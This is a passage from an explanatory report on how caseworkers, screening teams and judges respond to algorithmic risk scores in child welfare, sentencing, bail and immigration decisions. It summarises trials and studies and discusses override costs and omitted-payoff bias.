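These interviews are better evidence of how workers reason than of how often the score changes a decision. Several workers said the score never affected their recommendations, but the researchers then watched one of them switch from no action to an investigation after she saw a high score, even though it was below the mandatory level. Thirteen people in one office are also too few to show how common these habits are, and nobody checked what later happened to the children.

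### Wrong scores and racial disparities

Two other studies used Allegheny's records to examine many more decisions. In 2020, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied how workers responded when a technical fault caused the tool to show some miscalculated scores. The researchers could compare the displayed scores with those the tool should have produced, but workers could not. According to Kawakami and colleagues, the study found that workers reliably detected and overrode the erroneous recommendations. De-Arteaga and her co-authors suggested that workers had checked the scores against other information, and the office visits two years later support that explanation.

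This is strong evidence that a human reviewer can catch a malfunction, but it doesn't settle what she should do when a correctly calculated score conflicts with her view of the case. When the model malfunctions, the "right" answer is the score it was supposed to give, whereas her disagreement with a correctly calculated score raises the question of whether the outcome the model predicts is the right guide at all.

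The other study, by Cheng and colleagues, combined four years of screening decisions with interviews. It found that workers' decisions were less racially unequal than decisions based on the score alone would have been. The research group GroupLens described the work in a blog post with the same title, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). Nobody in Allegheny let the score decide alone, so the comparison is with hypothetical decisions. More equal investigation rates serve one of the agency's strategic values. Whether they also served the children depends on how safe children were in the cases workers chose not to investigate, which investigation rates don't measure.

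Experienced workers may also be better able to judge when to depart from a score. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions followed the scores more closely than those of senior colleagues who had made such decisions before the tool existed. Child protection agencies have high staff turnover, so an agency could gradually lose the people best able to question a score.

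Risk models also have mixed effects on inequality. In *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact among US Children*, Eiermann (2024) used data on more than a million investigations in 121 US counties. After agencies adopted risk models, investigators confirmed maltreatment less often among Black and Hispanic children but more often among poor children and those at high risk. An agency that monitored only outcomes by race would have missed the increase among poor and high-risk children.

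### A randomised trial with hospital records

To find out whether a score makes children safer, researchers need an outcome that the agency doesn't control. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, used hospital records from across Colorado. They ran a randomised trial in one of the state's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022, covering 4,681 children in 2,832 reports.

Each weekday morning, three or four teams of about five county workers screen the reports that have arrived since their last meeting. They look up the family's history, hear the full allegation read aloud and talk until they agree on what to do. During the trial, a computer randomly assigned each household to one of two groups. The software showed the team a score from 1 to 20 for every child in the first group, but no scores for the control group. Families stayed in the same group if somebody reported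 them again.

The tool resembled Allegheny's and also predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years. Its developers trained it on about 500,000 past records. If an agency later removed one of two children, the model would give that child the higher score about 76 per cent of the time. The predicted chance of removal was under 0.5 per cent at a score of 1, 14 per cent at 15 and 48 per cent at 20.

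The workers knew that the model didn't use the current allegation, and they were free to ignore the score, so the teams had a clear job of their own. The software made no recommendation and there was no default to investigate, so a team that set aside a score of 20 was not formally overriding anything. Managers encouraged workers to consult the tool but did not penalise those who didn't. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could have seen it.

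Grimon and Mills counted six kinds of hospital visits that doctors and researchers associate with maltreatment, starting 30 days after each child entered the trial. They combined the six into an index of harm. The p-value in the table is the probability of observing a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect.

| Outcome | Average without the tool | Difference with the tool | p-value |
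|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index, in standard deviations | 0 | −0.05 | 0.046 |
| Injury admissions per child | 0.166 | −0.034 (21% lower) | 0.068 |
| Emergency, urgent or trauma admissions | 0.543 | −0.069 (13% lower) | 0.112 |
| Substance-related visits | 0.079 | −0.034 (44% lower) | 0.063 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 0.137 | −0.016 (12% lower) | 0.335 |
| Visits for assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −0.005 (34% lower) | 0.142 |
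| Visits with a maltreatment diagnosis | 0.012 | −0.002 (16% lower) | 0.585 |

All seven differences favour the tool, but most are imprecise. The trial's best-known result is a 21 per cent fall in injury admissions, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 40 per cent to a very slight rise. The effect was largest among the worst-affected children. About 1.5 per cent of the control group were in the top 1 per cent of the harm index for the whole sample, compared with 0.6 per cent of the group with the tool, a difference of about 20 children. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it is weaker evidence than a p-value of 0.004 would normally be.

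Rhema Vaithianathan, whose research centre developed the tool, also co-leads the research programme that includes the trial. However, the researchers registered the hospital outcomes before analysing them, and the developers had no access to the hospital records.

### Better choices without more investigations

The investigation rate stayed at around 30 per cent in teams with the tool, so more investigations don't explain the result. The teams also didn't shift their investigations towards children with high scores. With or without the tool, they were about as likely to investigate a child with a score of 20 as a child with a low score.

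The teams with the tool neither investigated more families nor followed the score. To find out what changed, Grimon and Mills compared the children whom teams with and without the tool had decided not to investigate. They had assigned families at random, so the two groups should have faced the same dangers at the start. The agency did little or nothing for the children it left alone, so if those children did better in one group, the teams in that group had probably picked out the safer families. The harm index for these children was 0.06 standard deviations lower when teams had the tool.

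By itself this could be luck. If the group with the tool had happened to contain healthier children, its uninvestigated children would have been healthier too. But among the children they did visit, investigators found injuries more often in that group, in about 11 per cent of investigations compared with 6 per cent in the control group. Better choices by the teams would produce that pattern, but a generally healthier group would not.

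The teams' notes partly explain how they chose. With the tool, workers were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". The researchers think that the score saved teams the work of adding up a long history and let them focus on what had changed in the family. The benefits were concentrated in harder cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes or discussed the case for at least 15 minutes. The differences in word use are modest, though, and the researchers can't rule out that seeing any number just reminded workers to consider the family's past.

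### High risk and the benefit of an investigation

Another possible reason why teams didn't follow the score is that it answers a different question from theirs. It estimates how likely a bad outcome is for a child. A team with a limited number of investigators also needs to know how much difference a visit would make. For child $i$, that benefit is

$$b_i = h_i(0) - h_i(1)$$

where $h_i(0)$ is the harm to expect if nobody investigates and $h_i(1)$ is the harm to expect if somebody does. Suppose an agency can investigate one of two children, with these invented figures:

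| | Score | Chance of serious harm without a visit | Chance with a visit | Benefit of the visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child A | 19 | 40% | 38% | 2 points |
| Child B | 9 | 15% | 5% | 10 points |

Child A is in much more danger, but a caseworker already sees the family every week and another investigation would add little. Child B's family is new to the agency, and the report describes a problem that a visit could fix. Anyone who ranks the children by risk will choose A, even though visiting B would prevent five times as much harm.

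In Colorado, many high-scoring children already had open cases, and the agency had investigated 30 per cent of those with the highest score within the previous year. Grimon and Mills infer from the pattern of results that workers seem to have considered the likely benefit of a visit as well as the level of risk. No team wrote down an estimate of benefit, and the trial could not measure the benefit for an individual child.

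The distinction also changes how a manager should read an override log. A supervisor in Allegheny who declines to investigate a child with a score of 19 might be ignoring long-term risk, or she might accept that the risk is high but think that a fourth investigation in two years won't reduce it. The manager could tell which only from her written reasons.

### Would the score have done better alone?

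State law ruled out a third group, in which the score alone would decide. Some allegations, such as a clear report of sexual abuse, require an investigation even if the child has no history and a low score. The agency cannot investigate other reports, even if the family has a long record, because what the caller describes doesn't meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect. Workers could not apply either rule from the score alone, because it did not include the current allegation.

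Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. In the control group, they compared each team's actual decision with the one the score would have produced. When the two agreed, the researchers already knew the outcome. When the team had investigated a child whose score was too low to lead to a visit, the researchers assumed that the child would have been just as well off without one. When only the score would have led to an investigation, they tried a range of assumptions about how much the visit would have helped.

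These assumptions favour the score because no child can do worse under them, so the score alone is bound to look better than the workers alone. Even so, average harm was slightly lower in the real group where teams had both the score and their own judgement than under the score alone, unless one assumes that an investigation has an implausibly large effect. The difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that people and algorithm together would outperform automation. A more cautious reading is that the teams did at least about as well as an optimistic estimate of the score alone.

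The agency had also deliberately limited the model in this comparison by leaving out the current allegation, partly so that workers would have information of their own to contribute. A model using the hotline report might do much better in the comparison. The researchers also imagined an agency that knew in advance which children would suffer the most harm. If investigations are very effective, that agency would have done better than the real teams, so there may be room for a better tool.

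The calculation most relevant to Allegheny concerns a default like the one the county applies at 18. Grimon and Mills looked at children with a score of 20 whom the teams had not investigated. Without the tool, these children later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above the control group's average, so a rule that forced an investigation might have protected some of them. With the tool, the figure was only 0.1 above the average. Teams that saw the score and still decided against a visit had mostly left alone children who were about as safe as the rest, so a mandatory investigation would have added costs but little protection.

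That result is based on few children, and the p-value for the difference at a score of 20 is 0.070. It also comes from teams who discuss each case and have no default decision. A single supervisor with a full queue might miss what a team of five would notice, so the result doesn't show that Allegheny should drop its rule.

### Disparities in the trial

In the control group, Black children were about 20 percentage points more likely than other children to be investigated, and the gap was 60 points among children with below-median scores. When teams could see the score, they investigated low-scoring Black children at about the same rate as other low-scoring children, and the researchers detected no increase in harm to them.

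Those numbers are uncertain because only about 4 per cent of the children, 170 in all, were Black, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. Across all scores, access to the tool lowered the investigation rate for Black children by an estimated 13 percentage points, with a wide margin of error. A rise in harm among so few children would have been hard to detect.

The trial's health estimates are also uncertain. In the control group, girls and Black, Hispanic and low-income children suffered more harm than other children, and these gaps were 50 to 80 per cent smaller with the tool. None of the reductions is statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result for the four groups together, but Grimon and Mills withdrew that result after tracing it to the way a software command handled their data.

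Using the score alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than workers investigated without it, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm for those children. So following the score more closely seems to have made decisions fairer for one group of children, while departing from it made them fairer for others. How often staff agree with the tool would therefore be a misleading measure of fairness for some of these families.

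### How caseworkers explain away a score

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of screening meetings in Douglas County, Colorado. This was a different agency with its own tool and randomised trial. Transcripts can record what people say when a score surprises them, which averages from a trial don't. The researchers had usable video of 41 meetings covering 207 reports, and teams had access to the score for only some of these reports.

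Teams reviewed the family's history, read the new report and reached an initial view before they looked at the score. If the score supported their view, they said so and moved on. The researchers never saw a team criticise a score that agreed with its view.

Scores in the middle of the range were of little use. Workers had to decide whether to investigate, and an 8 or a 12 didn't favor either choice. One called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed the predicted chance of removal at each score, so a team could have agreed to investigate above a certain level of risk, but none did. They discussed only the score, as the workers in the other Colorado trial had. Supervisors in Allegheny had the same trouble with scores between about 10 and 14. These were often the cases where workers were least sure and would have welcomed help.

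When a very high or low score contradicted a team's view, the team usually attributed the difference to a fault in the tool. Teams argued that the tool relied too much on the past. One team decided against investigating a family with a score of 19 because the concerns about the parents' drug use were old and the agency had already looked into them. Teams also thought that the tool gave too much weight to particular factors, such as alcohol, and that it lacked relevant facts, such as that a family was already seeing a social worker or that the child didn't stay overnight with the parent who had the record.

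Many of these explanations were reasonable, but some were mistaken. One worker thought a score was low because the only history was a single drink-driving charge. But the tool didn't use parents' criminal records at all, which teams rarely remembered. She may well have been right to worry about the family's recent troubles, which the model also had no data on. Workers can make a sound decision while misunderstanding the software, so agencies should be careful about treating their explanations as reports of faults in the model.

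A high score changed the outcome in only two cases, both times by making the team look again at facts it already had. In the first, a team had decided not to act on an allegation of physical abuse because key information was missing. A score of 16 led one member to argue that the team should take the uncertainty more seriously, since nobody could rule out that a child's cuts came from abuse. The second was an allegation of sexual abuse involving a child who already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, the team contacted the colleagues in charge of that case and proposed a joint investigation.

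Eiermann and colleagues also found no statistical association between scores and decisions across the reports, and took this to confirm that the scores rarely led workers to reconsider. The larger Colorado trial gives a reason to doubt that inference. The investigation rate hardly varied with the score there either, yet access to the tool seems to have changed which children the teams chose to investigate. The transcripts are better evidence because they show what happened after a team saw a surprising score.

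The two agencies' procedures may explain part of the difference. In the larger trial, teams saw the score after hearing the allegation but before debating what to do, whereas teams in Douglas County saw it after they had formed a view. A score seen earlier can affect which questions people ask, while people who have just agreed on a decision have a reason to defend it. Neither study tested the effect of timing, however. The Douglas County recordings also date from soon after the tool's introduction, and the workers knew researchers were recording them.

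### When departing from the score helped

The larger Colorado trial gives the best support for letting workers depart from a score. Children there appear to have come to less harm, while the agency carried out no more investigations than before. Less harm is good for each child, and an agency with a fixed number of investigators has to limit how many investigations it carries out. Workers achieved both results without giving priority to high-scoring children, so in that county the practical and strategic values did not require different decisions.

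But Grimon and Mills randomised access to the score, not the freedom to depart from it. Their result supports giving such teams a score and letting them decide. It doesn't establish that any particular departure was right, or that the freedom itself caused the improvement. To test the effect of that freedom, they would have had to require some teams to follow the score, as far as the law allows, while others used their judgement.

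The individual cases are easier to judge when the tool's inputs were wrong. When the tool counted a father who was in jail and had no contact with his child, the workers who set the score aside corrected a clear error about the household without sacrificing anything the county wanted. They freed an investigator for another case and, if they were right that there was no other danger, spared the family an unnecessary visit.

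The Douglas County family with a score of 19 is harder to judge. The workers said that the parents' drug use was in the past. They may have recognized something the model did not account for, or found reasons to dismiss a warning they should have heeded. The transcripts cover only the meeting, and nobody has compared the workers' reasons with what later happened to the children.

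## Judges and risk scores: telling a different goal from a mistake

When a judge gives probation to a defendant with a high risk score, the court record contains a score and a sentence that don't match. She may have had a goal other than reducing crime, such as showing mercy to a 19-year-old. She may have learned something at the hearing that the score left out. She may also have been prejudiced, or wrong about how likely the defendant was to reoffend. A court administrator would want to respond differently to each of these four explanations, but the record could be the same for all of them.

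In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) tried to separate some of these explanations using records of thousands of sentencing decisions from before and after Virginia's courts began using a risk score.

### What Virginia's score recommended

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, it also set a goal of using risk assessment to keep 25 per cent of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. According to *Judging Risk*, a study of how judges use risk assessment, no other state had yet built it into sentencing guidelines for this purpose.

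Stevenson and Doleac's 2019 working paper, an earlier version of the study, describes the statewide score, which came into use in July 2002. It applied to people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who had no convictions for violence and whose guideline sentence was jail or prison. A probation officer or prosecutor added up points on a worksheet. Being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more previous terms in adult custody added 9. Gender, employment, marital status and criminal history also counted.

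If the total fell below a cut-off, the form sent to the judge had a ticked box beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The state's sentencing commission had set the cut-off to select the lowest-risk 25 per cent of defendants. This alternative, called diversion, meant probation or another sentence without custody. For someone whose guideline sentence was prison, it could also mean a shorter term in jail.

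Judges had to justify in writing any sentence outside the guidelines. The ticked box added diversion to the sentences the guidelines allowed but didn't rule out custody, so a judge could ignore the box and jail a low-risk defendant without giving a written reason.

### What changed in the courts

Stevenson and Doleac first compared defendants just above and just below the cut-off, who had almost the same score but different recommendations. Those just above it, whose box was not ticked, got sentences about 1.75 months longer (*Online Appendix*, 2023). The average sentence was 10.7 months, so the box clearly influenced judges.

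To find the overall effect, the researchers compared how outcomes changed for eligible and ineligible defendants after the score was introduced. This removes the effect of other changes in the courts, as long as they would have affected both groups equally.

| Outcome for eligible defendants | Estimated change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | +1.0 percentage points | 0.8 |
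| Sentence length | about +4% | 2.3 |
| New felony conviction within three years of sentencing | +0.8 points | 0.5 |
| New felony conviction within three years of release | +1.6 points | 0.6 |

The state had hoped to reduce custody without increasing crime. The first three estimates are consistent with no change. The fourth suggests that reoffending rose slightly, although the researchers found no clear rise when they counted new charges instead of convictions.

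Judges also responded when the box was empty, although an empty box was only supposed to leave the ordinary guidelines in force. The box could therefore change individual sentences without changing the total. The 2019 working paper estimates that sentences rose by about 10 per cent for the fifth of defendants with the highest predicted scores and fell by about 7 per cent for the fifth with the lowest.

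Judges also often departed from the score. Hausman's *Risk Assessment as Policy* cites the Virginia study as finding that judges overrode 57 per cent of recommendations for diversion and 27 per cent of recommendations against it.

### Leniency towards the young, and a racial gap

These departures followed a pattern. Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants who had the same risk score and guideline sentence, allowing for differences between judges. Defendants under 23 got sentences about 23 per cent shorter than older defendants did. Women's sentences were about an eighth shorter than men's, and Black defendants' sentences were about an eighth longer than other defendants'.

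Judges may have been lenient because they could tell that the young defendants in front of them were less dangerous than their scores suggested. The researchers tested this by building their own prediction of reoffending from a wider set of records. Accounting for this prediction hardly changed the difference for young defendants, so they concluded that judges were probably pursuing other goals. US courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, because young people are more impulsive and more easily influenced by their friends. Every state also has a separate justice system for minors.

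The racial gap hardly moved in that test either, so the statistics for young defendants and Black defendants look much alike. It is still reasonable to call leniency towards the young a goal and to suspect prejudice in the racial gap, but for a reason the data don't contain. Judges can publicly justify leniency towards the young in court, and there is no such justification for sentencing Black defendants more harshly. Facts about the cases that are missing from the records could still explain some of both the racial gap and the leniency.

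The score itself also favoured white defendants. Among people with the same guideline sentence, the 2019 working paper found that white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely than Black defendants to be classed as low risk, largely because of differences in previous custody, employment, gender and marital status. An abstract of the study in the AI Incident Database (2019) adds that judges followed recommendations for leniency more often when the defendant was white. Sentencing in Virginia was already unequal before the state introduced the score, however, and the researchers found no overall change in racial disparities afterwards, though their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase.

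Mercy for the young can't explain why judges rejected most recommendations for diversion, since a merciful judge would have accepted them. Some judges may have thought the crime deserved custody however low the risk, and others may have had nowhere else to send defendants. The 2019 working paper cites research suggesting that judges diverted more low-risk defendants in counties that offered an alternative such as mental health treatment. Concern about where to send defendants would be a practical value in the sense used here, and the state could address it by paying for more treatment.

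It is also not always clear whose goals the sentences reflected. About nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia came from guilty pleas, and the prosecution and defence had often agreed on the sentence in advance. A judge had to approve the deal, but some of the leniency that appears to come from judges may have come from prosecutors.

### What strict adherence would have done

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if courts had followed the recommendations. The results depend on what counts as following them, because diversion could include a short jail term and the score came with no instructions for people above the cut-off, so they tested several rules in the appendix. The table gives the change in the chance of custody, in percentage points.

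| Simulated rule | All eligible defendants | Under 23, relative to older defendants | Black, relative to other defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| No low-risk defendant goes to jail or prison | −19.3 | +12.1 | +3.4 |
| Low-risk defendants get 12 months in jail if their guideline sentence was prison, and no custody otherwise | −7.3 | +7.6 | −0.2 |
| As in the second rule, and everyone else gets the average sentence for their score and guideline | +4.7 | +11.4 | −2.3 |
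| No custody for low-risk defendants, and the average sentence for everyone else | −7.3 | +15.8 | +1.2 |

Three of the four rules would have reduced custody, as the state wanted. The exception probably results from the method. An average sentence is almost never zero, so that rule would jail even the higher-risk defendants whom judges did not jail.

Every rule would have widened the gap between young and older defendants. The score's actual use widened it by only 4 to 5 points, because judges used their discretion to protect young defendants from most of its effect. The published abstract lists "increased sentences for youth" as a drawback of strict adherence, but these figures are relative to older defendants. Under the first rule, nobody would have received a longer sentence than the judge actually gave. Young defendants would have benefited less than older ones because fewer of them had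 low scores.

None of the differences by race in the table is statistically distinguishable from zero. There is clearer evidence that the first rule would have made Black defendants' sentences about 18 per cent longer relative to those of other defendants.

The simulation covers sentences but not crime, because nobody can observe what people in jail would have done if free. There is also reason to doubt that following the score strictly would have prevented much crime. Given one person who reoffended and one who didn't, the score ranked the first as riskier only 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The researchers' own model used far more information and reached 59 per cent, so the low accuracy was due less to Virginia's tool than to how hard reoffending is to predict.

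### Omitted-payoff bias

An evaluator who assesses sentences only by whether defendants reoffend will count mercy as a mistake. Economists call this omitted-payoff bias. It occurs when an evaluator leaves out something the decision-maker values, so a choice that serves the decision-maker's goals looks like an error.

Suppose a judge has one jail place and two defendants. Based on the records, A, who is 20, has a 50 per cent chance of reoffending, and B, who is 45, has a 40 per cent chance. Jailing a defendant is worth one point for each percentage point of risk it removes. The table describes four judges.

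| Judge | Value of jailing A | Value of jailing B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes off 20 points for jailing anyone under 23 | 50 − 20 = 30 | 40 | Jail B |
| Learned at the hearing that A's risk is really 30% | 30 | 40 | Jail B |
| Wrongly believes that A's risk is 30% | 30 | 40 | Jail B |
| Adds 20 points because of B's race | 50 | 40 + 20 = 60 | Jail B |

An evaluator who has only the records would say that all four judges jailed the wrong person, and that jailing A instead would have prevented ten more offences per hundred such pairs. That criticism is right about the third and fourth judges. The second judge made the better choice even by the evaluator's own standard. The first judge accepted more crime to keep a young man out of jail, and whether she should have is a question about values.

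Better predictions would help only the third judge. The first already knows the risks, so showing her the score again won't change her mind. If the legislature thinks a deduction of 20 points is too large, it has to say so in the law or the guidelines.

Follow-up data could identify the second judge, because about 30 per cent of the young defendants she releases would reoffend, compared with 50 per cent of those the other two release. The first and third judges are harder to tell apart, because consistently forgiving young men leads to the same decisions as consistently underestimating their risk. A court could ask judges to write down their estimate of the risk before they decide, in which case the first would write 50 per cent and the third 30 per cent.

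A simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), cited in the 2019 working paper, suggested that letting an algorithm decide who stays in jail before trial could reduce crime by up to 24 per cent without jailing more people. Stevenson and Doleac argue that this kind of research may have overestimated judges' errors, because judges are also reluctant to jail young people before trial. This is a reason to expect smaller gains from algorithms, but how much smaller can't be estimated from Virginia's sentencing data.

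A judge can also act against her own goals by following a score. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018), an advocacy group's summary of a legal article, reports a survey in which only 29 per cent of Virginia judges were "very familiar" with the risk tool they used. A judge who doesn't know that youth raises the score may read a high number as a sign of bad character. She would then punish a 20-year-old more severely for being young, which she normally treats as a reason for mercy, and her decision would be recorded as agreement with the score.

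### What bail decisions can reveal

Judges override bail recommendations in both directions, but at different rates. Hausman mentions criminal cases in which judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and more than half of recommendations to detain. In Virginia, by contrast, they more often overrode recommendations for leniency. These rates show which way judges lean relative to a tool, but not whether the judges or the tool had the better view of a case, since sensible judges would often override a tool with a very low threshold for detention.

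Kentucky's bail reform allows a more precise comparison. Albright found that recommendations for lenient bail widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, so differences in measured risk can't explain the gap. Judges may have followed the recommendations more often for white defendants, but the wider gap alone doesn't prove that they did.

But Albright also found that some judges followed the recommendations much more than others, and the 2019 working paper attributes much of the racial effect in early bail research to differences between regions. Suppose judges in one county follow 80 per cent of release recommendations and judges in another follow 40 per cent, regardless of the defendant's race. If the first county has 80 white and 20 Black low-risk defendants, and the second has 20 white and 80 Black, then 72 per cent of the white defendants and 48 per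 cent of the Black defendants go free.

The state is still responsible for that result, because it introduced a policy that helped one group more than another. But the remedy would be different, because training individual judges to avoid bias would do little about a gap that comes from judges in one county following the recommendations less often.

### When a score changes how much risk matters

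So far the judge's goals have been fixed, and the score has only given her information about the defendant. If seeing a score also makes her care more about risk, her decisions will change even when her estimate of the risk doesn't.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) reports an online experiment that tested this with 2,140 members of the US public. Some decided whether to release defendants before trial, and others decided whether the government should lend people money for home improvements. Both decisions involve more than risk, because defendants have a claim to liberty and the loans are meant to help people on low incomes.

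Earlier experiments did not show why risk assessments changed people's decisions. In one, 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions, and a risk assessment made them more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a wealthier one. The assessment might have changed how risky the judges thought each defendant was, or how much they cared about that risk. To separate these possibilities, Green and Chen estimated how risky a person seemed to participants, and then how likely participants were to detain or refuse someone who seemed that risky.

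The risk assessment made participants' predictions more accurate, but it also changed how they acted on those predictions. In the bail cases, participants became more sensitive to differences in risk, so a given increase in a defendant's perceived risk raised the chance of detention more than before. This increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 per cent. In the loan cases, they became more cautious at every level of risk, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3 per cent.

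If officials behaved like this, a loan programme could become less generous without anyone deciding that it should. A manager who checked only whether predictions had improved would think the tool was a success. But the participants were not officials, and nobody's liberty or home depended on their answers. Green and Chen cite research in which judges had many of the same biases as the public, so their result is a good reason to test real officials, but we can't use it to estimate how much officials' decisions would change.

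### When departing from a recommendation feels costly

A judge may also follow a recommendation she disagrees with, without changing her values or her view of the risk, because she fears being wrong on her own. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this behavior. In the model, the judge wants what the algorithm's designer wants, except that a mistake hurts her more if she made it against the algorithm's advice. The extra harm might come from an audit or public criticism. It might also be psychological, since people tend to feel losses more strongly than gains, and the recommendation may set the baseline from which she measures a loss.

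Let $c_I$ be the cost of jailing someone who would not have reoffended, and $c_{II}$ the cost of releasing someone who does. Without a recommendation, the judge does best to release a defendant if his chance of reoffending is no higher than

$$p^* = \frac{c_I}{c_I + c_{II}}$$

If the algorithm recommends jail, she faces an extra cost, $\Delta_{II}$, when she releases him and he reoffends. If it recommends release, she faces an extra cost, $\Delta_I$, when she jails him needlessly. Her thresholds become

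$$p^{\text{jail}} = \frac{c_I}{c_I + c_{II} + \Delta_{II}}, \qquad p^{\text{release}} = \frac{c_I + \Delta_I}{c_I + c_{II} + \Delta_I}$$

With invented figures of 40 for $c_I$, 60 for $c_{II}$, 40 for $\Delta_{II}$ and 20 for $\Delta_I$, the judge would release defendants with a risk of up to 40 per cent without a recommendation. A recommendation to jail lowers that limit to 29 per cent, and a recommendation to release raises it to 50 per cent.

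Suppose a judge hears a defendant's evidence, takes into account the algorithm's advice to jail him, and puts his risk at 35 per cent. By her own values and the designer's, she should release him, but she jails him. She was meant to combine the algorithm's advice with what she learned in court, but her decision does not reflect what she learned. An administrator who saw only that she had followed the advice might conclude that she trusted it.

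Some field evidence for this idea comes from Kentucky. Judges there already had the risk scores, yet the recommendation itself made them more lenient near the cut-off. Albright concludes that algorithms can change decisions by shifting incentives as well as by providing information. Her data can't show whether the judges feared criticism or were simply reluctant to depart from a default.

The 2019 working paper also examines Virginia's second tool, which was for sex offenders and could only raise the upper limit of the recommended sentence. After the state introduced it, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences fell by about 24 per cent. Several judges told the researchers that a low score could serve as a second opinion if someone they had treated leniently reoffended. That would explain why a tool designed to lengthen sentences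 shortened them, but the researchers arrived at this explanation after seeing the result, and few defendants were in this group.

McLaughlin and Spiess propose two changes to the algorithm. If judges are too afraid to override a recommendation to jail, the algorithm should make that recommendation less often. It could also make no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain, so the judge can use what she knows about those cases. Withholding a score loses some information, but perhaps not much that people would use, since the child protection workers in Douglas County got little help from scores in the middle of the range.

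Both proposals assume that the designer knows how reluctant judges are to depart from a recommendation, which would be hard to measure in a real court. Judges may also misread the absence of a recommendation. Virginia's empty box was supposed to leave the ordinary guidelines in force, but judges seem to have treated it as a reason for custody. A court that withheld borderline scores would have to tell its judges what a missing score meant.

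## How workload, rules and blame limit an operator's choices

In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a judge who departs from a recommendation suffers for it only if she turns out to be wrong. Many operators face burdens even when they are right, because an override may mean filling in a form, persuading a manager or making the next client wait longer. These burdens arise before anyone knows how the case will end. An agency can therefore leave an operator free to decide and still make overriding much more work than accepting.

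### A form for overrides only

Suppose a caseworker in a benefits office reviews recommendations to grant or refuse payments. In this invented example, correcting a wrong recommendation is worth 60 minutes of effort to her, and wrongly changing a right one costs her the same. Let $p$ be the chance, in her view, that the recommendation is wrong, and let $c$ be the number of minutes that an override adds to her work. She overrides if

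$$60p - 60(1-p) > c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{60 + c}{120}$$

Without paperwork, a caseworker overrides the system whenever she is more than 50 per cent confident that it is wrong. If she has to fill in a 15-minute form for overrides but not for acceptances, she needs to be more than 62.5 per cent confident, so she lets a refusal stand even when she is 60 per cent sure that it is wrong. An hour-long form would stop her from overriding any decision, however sure she was.

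If the agency asks for reasons whichever way she decides, she spends the 15 minutes either way, and the threshold goes back to 50 per cent. But a caseworker with 30 cases a week would then spend seven and a half hours on forms. The agency could instead ask for one sentence on every case, or for full reasons in a few cases that the software picks at random before she decides.

A higher threshold can be an improvement. Some caseworkers overrate their own judgement, and if they are usually mistaken when they think a recommendation is probably wrong, the form prevents some bad overrides. Written reasons also help managers tell a sensible correction from a prejudiced one. But an agency that introduces the form only to keep better records may not realise that it has also changed the decisions.

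Officials who use the UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases system (IPIC) have to explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. IPIC applies rules to case records and recommends what action officials should consider next. According to Privacy International, a campaign group that has examined the training materials, these recommendations cover deportations, conditions of immigration bail and cases under the EU Settlement Scheme. The Home Office told the ICO, the UK's information regulator, that the wider programme aims to free staff from searching for the next suitable case so that they can spend more time on casework. Privacy International argues that having to explain only rejections pushes officials towards acceptance. Its *ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025) raised this with the regulator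 in August.

The Home Office requires officials to give reasons for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one, which makes rejection more work. How much this changes decisions depends on how long an explanation takes and how sure officials usually are. A low rejection rate wouldn't show that the rule discourages rejections, since officials might accept most recommendations because most are sound. The Home Office could test the rule's effect by also requiring reasons for acceptances in some offices and comparing their rejection rates with those of other offices.

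### Time to look at the file

A caseworker can't judge a recommendation until she has looked into the case. Suppose she knows from experience that one recommendation in ten is wrong, that reading the file would show her whether this is one of them, and that a correction is worth 60 minutes of her time. Reading the file is then worth a tenth of that, or 6 minutes. She will read it if it takes 5 minutes, but if it takes 10 she will accept the recommendation without reading the file.

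The override form also makes reading less worthwhile. Each mistake she finds now takes 15 minutes to correct, so finding it is worth 45 minutes instead of 60, and reading the file is worth only 4.5 minutes. She stops reading even the files that take 5 minutes to read. Her manager would see fewer overrides and might conclude that the system had become more accurate.

*Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) reports interviews with six officials from German federal, state and municipal agencies. The officials said that colleagues outside the digital units often had very heavy workloads, so overseeing an imperfect tool felt like an extra duty instead of a relief. This is weak evidence of how workload affects actual decisions, because the officials were describing other people's work and were all recruited through a course on AI.

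In the larger Colorado trial, scores helped most in cases that teams discussed at length. But the teams chose which cases to discuss longer, so the extra time may not have caused the benefit. To test that, an agency would have to give some teams more time than others for similar cases.

### Checks that cover only the overrides

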